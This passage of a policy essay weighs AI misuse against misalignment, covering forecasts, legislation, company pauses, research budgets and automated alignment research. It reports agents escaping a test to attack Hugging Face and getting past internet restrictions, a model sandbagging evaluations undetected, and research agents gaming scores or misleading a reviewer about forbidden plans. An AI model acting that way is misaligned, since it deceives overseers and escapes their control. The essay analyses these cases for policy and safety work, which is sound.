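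An older set of forecasts puts the peak of misuse risk much later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calculates the yearly risks implied by predictions for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Both superforecasters and experts expected the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic to be higher from 2030 to 2050 than before 2030, then to fall after 2050. The experts' figure nearly doubled between the first two periods. If they are right, misuse risk would still be rising when AI automated research on either path in the table. Misalignment risk could still overtake it by growing faster, and a doubling over two decades is very slow compared with Redwood's curve.

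### Already ahead, or never

A person can accept the usual view that misuse will cause the first catastrophe, and not expect a takeover this year, but still think misalignment is already the larger danger, because even a small probability of takeover can mean more expected deaths. Extending Redwood's curve down to a twofold speed-up gives a risk of about 0.09%, or some 7 million expected deaths, far more than any of the epidemic figures.

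*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts thought engineered and natural pathogens were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The AI category wasn't limited to misalignment, and an AI system that helps someone build a weapon could arguably count as a risk from AI or from the weapon. The result therefore doesn't show which kind of AI risk the forecasters had in mind.

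At the other extreme, yieldthought expected misuse to remain the larger danger permanently, because a society that learned to prevent it would have learned to prevent misalignment too. Developments in 2026 count somewhat against this, since they suggest that progress on one problem doesn't guarantee progress on the other. OpenAI reported that Astra was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, which helps against misuse, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

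A better argument that misalignment risk will never overtake misuse risk is that alignment might work. The risk of people using AI to seize power could then keep growing while the risk of AI takeover stayed low. Even if alignment worked only partly, misalignment risk might overtake the risk of misuse by terrorists in the late 2020s but never overtake misuse risk as a whole.

Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the evidence didn't justify great confidence that misaligned power-seeking is a large existential risk, or that it isn't one. Three years later there is much more evidence that agents will knowingly break rules to reach a goal, and that their developers are losing some ability to anticipate it. There is still no case of an AI system trying to gain lasting power for itself. The newer evidence makes it hard to defend a takeover probability close to zero, but it isn't enough to determine whether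 Redwood's 5% should be 1% or 20%. That difference could move the crossover by years.

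## What the order implies for policy

Even if misuse is likely to cause the first AI catastrophe, the order alone doesn't justify regulating misuse first and leaving misalignment for later. The choice also depends on how long each set of rules takes to make and whether rules against misuse help or hinder the control of AI systems themselves.

### Nearer risks as practice

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei argued that governments should start with misuse because he thought long-term risks were too distant to make policy about directly. He suggested treating work on nearer dangers as "practice" for the later ones. He wanted testing for weapons-related misuse to have top priority, and added that tests could also measure whether autonomous systems can escape control. In spoken answers recorded by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he called testing a scaffolding, because a government that begins by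 testing for one danger can add tests for others later.

Practice of this kind helps only where both dangers call for similar work, which varies by measure.

| Measure | Use against misuse | Use against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage of model weights | Stops thieves from getting a model and removing its safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to send out a copy of itself |
| Outside testing | Finds dangerous skills and weak safeguards | Can find deception and sabotage, if testers see unreleased models |
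| Incident reporting | Shows who is misusing models, and how | Gives early warning, if it covers internal tests |
| Refusal training | Blocks harmful requests | Little, since nobody has made a request |
| User screening | Keeps dangerous people away from a model | None while the model runs inside the company |
| Gene synthesis screening | Denies attackers materials | Some, if an AI system tries to order the same materials |

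Securing model weights (the trained parameters) helps against both misuse and misalignment. *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal by Anthropic (June 2026), proposes that developers guard against insiders as well as outside thieves. A misaligned model is in much the same position as a dishonest employee, so a company that already limits what one employee can copy is partly prepared for such a model. But the model may also be writing the company's security software, a kind of access few thieves have.

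Misuse testing is less useful as practice for misalignment testing than it looks. A tester measuring a model's knowledge of biology can usually assume that the model is trying to answer, while one looking for misalignment has to consider that it may be trying to pass. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could underperform on purpose without being caught. Years of misuse testing would leave a government with trained staff and a legal right to examine models, but could also teach its testers to trust scores too much.

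Incident reporting works only if the law's definitions cover the events that matter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But it counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have covered it.

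Anthropic's definition covers misalignment better. It includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The July agents were taking a hacking test that wasn't designed to elicit deception, so their attack could count if it were shown to reveal a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Evidence of misuse may also win political support for laws that cover both misuse and misalignment. According to the research group LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan said that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities had led her to support a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* lists the bill's main requirements for large developers as published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year. All of these could help against misalignment too. But the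 article calls it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill, because a bad audit wouldn't prevent a company from releasing its model.

The record since 2023 only modestly supports the argument that practice on misuse prepares companies to handle misalignment. Companies did learn to guard against dangerous users. But OpenAI wasn't running its system for reading models' reasoning on the tests from which its agents escaped in July 2026. One failure at one company doesn't refute the argument, but it does count against it, because practice on misuse was supposed to prepare companies to supervise their own agents.

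### Where the aims conflict

Most measures that help against one danger at least do no harm to the other. The main exception is the speed of AI development. Suppose the head of an AI company is worried mostly about misuse, and believes that the company is more responsible than its rivals. The reasoning could go like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon.
2. A less responsible company or government might use it to dominate others.
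3. It is therefore safer to build it first.
4. The company should develop its models as fast as it can and release only as much as it needs to pay for the work.

If the main danger is misalignment, and alignment is hard, this is close to the worst possible plan. It leaves less time for safety research and puts the most capable systems where few outsiders can examine them. Companies or countries can follow it without bad intentions, because several can each believe that they are the responsible one.

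Racing to build frontier models first makes much more sense as a response to rival rulers than to terrorists. Terrorists aren't going to train a frontier model, so there is no point in trying to do it before them. The threat of terrorism is a reason for secrecy and for having only a few trusted developers, which can reduce outside scrutiny, but it doesn't by itself require a race.

In 2023, Amodei argued that restricting rivals' access to chips would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. That would reconcile keeping a lead with being cautious if America used its lead to slow down. But a country that believes powerful AI will decide who dominates the world has a strong reason to keep extending its lead instead.

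The net benefit of a delay depends on whether one measures the two risks by the chance of a catastrophe or by expected deaths. Suppose companies wait a year before building systems that make AI research ten times as fast, and the year's safety work cuts the chance of takeover from Redwood's 5% to 3%. At the higher of the epidemic forecasts given earlier, the world would face an extra 1.5% risk from misuse during that year. The chance of a catastrophe would fall by only about half a percentage point. On the same assumptions as before, though, the delay would add 37,500 expected deaths from misuse and prevent 160 million from takeover.

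If a one-year delay cut the takeover risk by only one percentage point, catastrophe would become slightly more likely overall, but the delay would still save about 80 million expected lives. Nobody knows how much a year would reduce the risk, and a rival that didn't delay could cancel the benefit. Defenders could also use the year to prepare for misuse, which would reduce the expected harm from it during the delay.

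### Open-weight models

Fear of misuse by small groups gives the clearest reason to restrict open-weight models. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei explained that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, change its behavior and cut off a user. The company can do none of these once it has published the weights. Bengio, who had supported open source throughout his career, thought publishing dangerous systems would give "all the bad actors" access to them. Neither wanted to ban every open model. Amodei thought the risks from those released so far were fairly limited, and Bengio wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and to keep updating the definition.

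The risk of misalignment gives reasons both for and against releasing model weights. If an open-weight model turns out to be misaligned, nobody can withdraw it, and a power to shut down AI systems is of little use when thousands of people have copies. But outside researchers can examine an open model's internal activity for hidden goals. Open models also trail the best closed ones by several months, so a first takeover attempt is more likely to come from a model that only its developer can inspect.

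The risk that someone will use AI to seize power is another reason for openness. If only three companies may run the most capable models, their leaders and the government that oversees them gain power over everyone else. Misuse risks include both a terrorist who gets an open model and a general who has the only good model, and keeping models closed protects people only from the terrorist.

A sensible compromise would be to keep models closed if tests show they exceed a set level of danger, and to give independent researchers deep access to them under supervision. But this wouldn't reach every developer. Anthropic's proposed obligations cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company, or a foreign one beyond the reach of American law, could still publish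 a dangerous model. For such models, governments have to rely on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic genes.

### What the rules cover

Legislators have mostly not followed the claimed order. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and its definition of such risks includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's published framework for complying with the law covers cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as well as sabotage and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

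These rules mainly require disclosure and risk management. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Because the law often requires companies to document what they already do, treating the dangers together is easier than it might sound.

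Anthropic's June proposal goes further. Developers would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review their conclusions, and the government could block or deter the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's essay from the same month still put misuse before autonomy, but he evidently no longer saw that order as a reason to test for misuse first.

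The second half of the proposal, which is about society's ability to withstand attacks, does reflect the order. It contains detailed plans for biology and cybersecurity, from masks and vaccines to replacing old software. For loss of control it offers only promising directions, such as ways to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers. Anthropic admits that this work is "less mature".

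The timing of reports is another weakness. Developers would publish a system card when they release a more capable model to the public, but would report on substantially riskier internal models only in a general risk report every six months. If time horizons double every four months, they nearly triple between reports. A company could start and stop using a misaligned model internally before publishing the report that should have covered it.

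By November, Anthropic had turned the proposal into a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and a federal judge would have to agree. Near-term risk is much easier to show for a model that can write working attacks than for one that might be hiding its aims, so the bill could still control misuse more strictly than misalignment, even though its wording treats them equally.

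Three newer federal bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.
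- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act is the best fit for misalignment because it applies before release. Hashim and colleagues think it could effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. However, the Act is only a discussion draft. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) points out that President Trump has opposed anything that might hinder the industry. The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. His administration has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

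### Pauses and calls to slow down

A company can respond to misuse risk by delaying a model's release or limiting who may use it. If the model misbehaves during training or internal tests, the company has to interrupt its own work. Both leading American developers did so in 2026.

OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations that month and said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. The immediate problem was agents acting without permission, though misuse played some part in these decisions because OpenAI was also worried about Astra's hacking ability.

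The pauses were short. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks is about an eighth of the doubling time. The pauses gave the companies time to repair their controls, but one company's pause does not slow its rivals.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, called for something more lasting in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A bill written in response would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can improve themselves. Tracking is a much smaller step than pacing, but nobody could enforce a limit on self-improvement without some way to measure it.

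In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited the summer's incidents as a reason for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. That month, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace. He had testified in 2023 that strict testing might cause a substantial and perhaps necessary slowdown. By September, misaligned agents had done more to put a slowdown on the agenda than any known case of misuse, although misuse was expected to be the earlier danger.

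### Waiting for evidence

Amodei gives the most careful case for regulating each danger only once it is clear what form it will take. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Rules written then could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He says this has happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own voluntary policies. Requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were left out. Laws are much harder to change than a company's own policies.

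He therefore supported disclosure first and binding rules only in 2026. He accepts that AI may later need much stricter controls, perhaps like those on nuclear material, but doesn't want to write those rules yet.

The difficulty is that laws take a long time. Suppose a government starts work on misalignment only when dangerous misuse has arrived. Its rules will be ready in time only if

gap between the two dangers > time to pass the rules + time to put them into force

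OpenAI rated a model High for AI self-improvement 16 months after it first rated one High in biology. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which is longer than that gap even without the time needed to pass it. The comparison is rough, because a High rating for self-improvement is still well short of the ability to take over. But time horizons that double every four months would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of its rules would start in December 2028. By then, misalignment could already be a larger yearly risk than misuse on the faster of the paths considered earlier.

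Passing a law may take even longer. In July 2023, Amodei told senators that restraints on biological misuse should be in place by 2025 or 2026. In early December 2026, Congress was still debating its main frontier AI bills.

Some early rules would have been reasonable guesses. At the same hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a kill switch that people would have to use if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, agents broke into other computers. Russell didn't need to know which company would build them or what test they would be taking. But his rule would have helped only if someone had noticed in time, and OpenAI's staff missed what the agents were doing.

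Amodei's argument is convincing for detailed requirements but much less so for general powers. A legislature could create an agency now, give it access to internal models, let it order an emergency halt, and leave the exact tests until people know more. The SAFE AI Act partly does this, since its emergency powers would start almost immediately. Bengio argued in 2023 that governments needed an agency because nobody could predict what rules they would want a few years later.

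An agency with broad powers could also abuse them. Anthropic wants to prevent political favouritism by letting the government act only on listed violations, or by making it go to court. A narrow list protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but whoever writes it must again know the dangers in advance. That is harder for misalignment than for biological weapons, because people know what an epidemic looks like but have never seen an AI system try to take over.

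## Dividing research effort between the two risks

One law can cover both misuse and misalignment, but a researcher who spends a year on one usually can't spend that year on the other. If misuse is likely to cause the first catastrophe, it may seem natural to pay for misuse research first. But what matters to a funder is how much harm another year of work would prevent, and that depends on four things:

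- the size of each risk
- how much another unit of work reduces it
- how long the research takes
- whether results from today's AI systems will apply to later ones

A danger's arrival date affects the last two items on the list, though it isn't on the list itself. A danger that arrives sooner leaves less time for slow research, but the systems that pose it will probably resemble the ones researchers can study now.

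The size of a risk doesn't by itself determine how much effort it should get, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people should prepare for many problems besides AI takeover, such as new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. A commenter objected that takeover would make all the others irrelevant. Moorhouse answered by comparing someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If they agree about everything else, the first should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. But other work is useful if there is no takeover, so the first should still value it about 0.4 times as highly as the second does (40% divided by 99%). A high estimate of takeover risk is therefore a strong reason to do more about takeover, but a much weaker reason to abandon other work. The commenter wasn't persuaded,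 because he put the chance of takeover at about 90% and thought the only remedy was not to build superintelligent AI.

### A budget of 100

Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide. Spending x on misuse prevents 4√x units of harm, and spending the rest on misalignment prevents 9√(100 − x). These numbers are invented. The square roots mean that each further unit achieves less than the one before, so four times the money only doubles the result. At the best split, moving a little money either way gains nothing:

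4 / (2√x) = 9 / (2√(100 − x))

The shares are then in proportion to 4² and 9², or 16 to 81, so misuse gets about 16% of the effort and misalignment about 84%. Misuse still gets a share, even though misalignment work is more than twice as effective, because the first few units of effort on either risk achieve more than later ones.

If only a third of present misalignment work carries over to later systems, the 9 becomes a 3 and the best split becomes 64 to 36. Misuse now gets most of the money, even though the size and timing of both risks are unchanged.

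| Misuse : misalignment | Harm prevented if all the work carries over | Harm prevented if a third of the misalignment work does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 64 : 36 | 86 | 50 |
| 50 : 50 | 92 | 49 |
| 16 : 84 | 98 | 43 |
| 0 : 100 | 90 | 30 |

A funder who can't tell which case is right loses little by splitting the money evenly. One who thinks the two cases equally likely should split it about 31 to 69. These results assume that returns grow with the square root of spending. If returns didn't diminish, it would be best to spend everything on whichever work was more effective.

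Nobody has measured how much misalignment work carries over to later models. In March 2026, OpenAI reported the reassuring finding that models were bad at controlling their written reasoning, but this no longer held by September. Some misuse research becomes outdated just as quickly. A filter that blocks this year's tricks for getting past a model's safeguards may be useless against next year's. Other misuse defenses last longer, such as better ventilation in buildings, which works against any airborne disease.

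### Lead time

Slow research has to start early to be of any use:

latest useful start = date of the danger − time the research takes

If catastrophic misuse is two years away and the research takes one year, a funder can wait a year. If takeover is five years away and the research takes six, the funder is already a year late. In that case, takeover research needs funding first, even though takeover would come later. The funder can move money between the two risks next year, but that won't make up for the lost time.

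The argument from lead time is in tension with the point about carry-over, because research that starts six years ahead has to use systems quite unlike the dangerous ones. Lead time is a good reason to start early on work that will stay useful as systems change, such as training researchers or finding ways to detect deception that don't depend on how a model is built, but a poor reason to spend years perfecting a fix for one model. It also doesn't always favour misalignment research, since some defences against misuse, like vaccines that work against many pathogens, are slow to develop too.

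The total effort spent on safety research needn't be fixed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes AI more capable, and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with a proportionally larger shift early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. For someone who starts with an estimate of 25%, it falls to 14%. The best tested rule that also takes computing power from capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model also treats catastrophe as a single hazard, so it can't show how to divide research effort between misuse and misalignment. But if it is even roughly right, increasing the total amount of safety research could matter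 more than the exact split.

### Where the effort goes now

Safety as a whole gets a small share of AI companies' resources. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full time on safety, or about 3%. The first three companies called the figure too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. Neither estimate separates misuse from misalignment.

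*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. It found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Its alignment category includes all kinds of training on human or AI feedback, which developers also use to make models refuse to help with weapons. Some of this alignment work is therefore aimed at misuse, so the trend is not clear evidence that companies favor work on misalignment over work on misuse.

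An earlier survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), used narrower categories. Of the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, it classified 0% as research on risks from AI systems interacting with one another and 0% as research on making misaligned models less dangerous. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to break out of a test and attack Hugging Face. The companies may have done work in these areas that they didn't publish, but the gaps suggest that a funder should ask which kinds of misalignment research are missing, as well as how much there is overall.

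Safety research at academic conferences seems to be moving towards security. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Among safety papers, the share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Much of that work is useful against attackers, though not all of it is about misuse. Other safety research lost share, but the field grew so much that the number of these papers still rose from roughly 30 to roughly 500.

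Silva objects to how AI safety researchers choose their problems. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. A funder who divides everything between two future catastrophes leaves nothing for work on discrimination by today's systems.

Governments fund research too. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work "won't change", though the new name might have meant giving up misalignment for misuse. The announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. It also announced a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and ruled out a focus on bias or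 freedom of speech. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

The institute's later work supports what he said. It has tested whether models can copy themselves, investigated its own agents' misbehaviour, and published research on how to align superintelligent AI. The new name came with more work on crime and an explicit exclusion of bias, but it didn't end the work on misalignment. The institute can afford both kinds of work more easily than most. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart.

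### Leaving the work to AI systems

The best argument for spending less on misalignment research now is that AI systems may soon do it far more cheaply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models that already help build their successors could also help align them, and a larger study followed in August.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). For each fault, the experiment went like this:

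1. Agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results.
3. Each agent proposed a training method, and a monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

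The agents found improvements for all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

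The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

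In a test closer to real development, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

If results like these hold up, it makes little sense to pay people for years to fix faults that agents could fix in days. But all ten faults already had good tests. Agents need a test to measure improvement, and some of the worst faults may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written one. Others may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

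Monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. Most were attempts to resubmit the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Research that relies on models whose reasoning is harder to read wouldn't have that protection.

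Misaligned systems might sabotage automated alignment research, but Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that it could fail even without sabotage. They imagine each generation of AI systems helping people judge whether the next one is safe to use. That requires judgments with no clear test of success, such as how far an experiment on a weak model applies to a strong one.

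People often get such judgments wrong, and training a system to win their approval encourages the mistakes they are least likely to notice. The systems may also make errors no human would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. In ordinary science, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but here the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

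More evidence may not help either. Suppose ten safety studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the fault if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one model have the same training, so their studies are likely to share assumptions. Errors also build up over generations. If each safety judgment has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%.

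Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing tests partly because of arguments like these, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Together they support deferring the work that a computer can check quickly and reliably. People should meanwhile build tests for new faults and learn how to combine evidence that isn't independent. Deferring everything would work only if AI systems were good at this research for long enough before they became dangerous. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly warn, about the wider effects of AI, that people can't always leave hard problems to later systems, because some decisions will come too soon and be hard to reverse.

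The argument for deferring work doesn't favour misuse research over misalignment research, though. Jailbreaks were one of the ten faults, and AI systems already find and fix many software flaws. A funder who expects cheap automated research should hold back on the easily tested parts of both fields.

### Work that serves both

Research that helps against both risks is a good choice for a funder who is unsure how to divide the money. Suppose the invented budget also includes this shared work, and its benefit against each risk is 3 times the square root of its share. It is then less effective against either risk than work aimed at that risk alone. If the benefits simply add up, the best split is 12 for misuse, 61 for misalignment and 27 for the shared work. If only a third of the benefit against misalignment carries over, the best split becomes 39, 22 and 39. The shared work gets more because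 half its original value came from reducing misuse, which doesn't depend on carry-over.

Containment is probably the clearest example of research that reduces both risks. A test environment that an agent can't escape protects outsiders whether the agent is following a criminal's orders or its own plan. Research on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, helps stop attackers from turning agents against their users. Developers may also learn from it how to keep an agent on its assigned task when something unexpected happens.

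Robustness research, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour, is another candidate. They accept that an alignment method could be worth using even if it increased misuse, as long as it reduced the risk of misalignment enough. To help people judge this, they suggest that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of whether the method would help malicious or irresponsible users. These assessments would take very little effort and would give funders information they can't get by counting papers.
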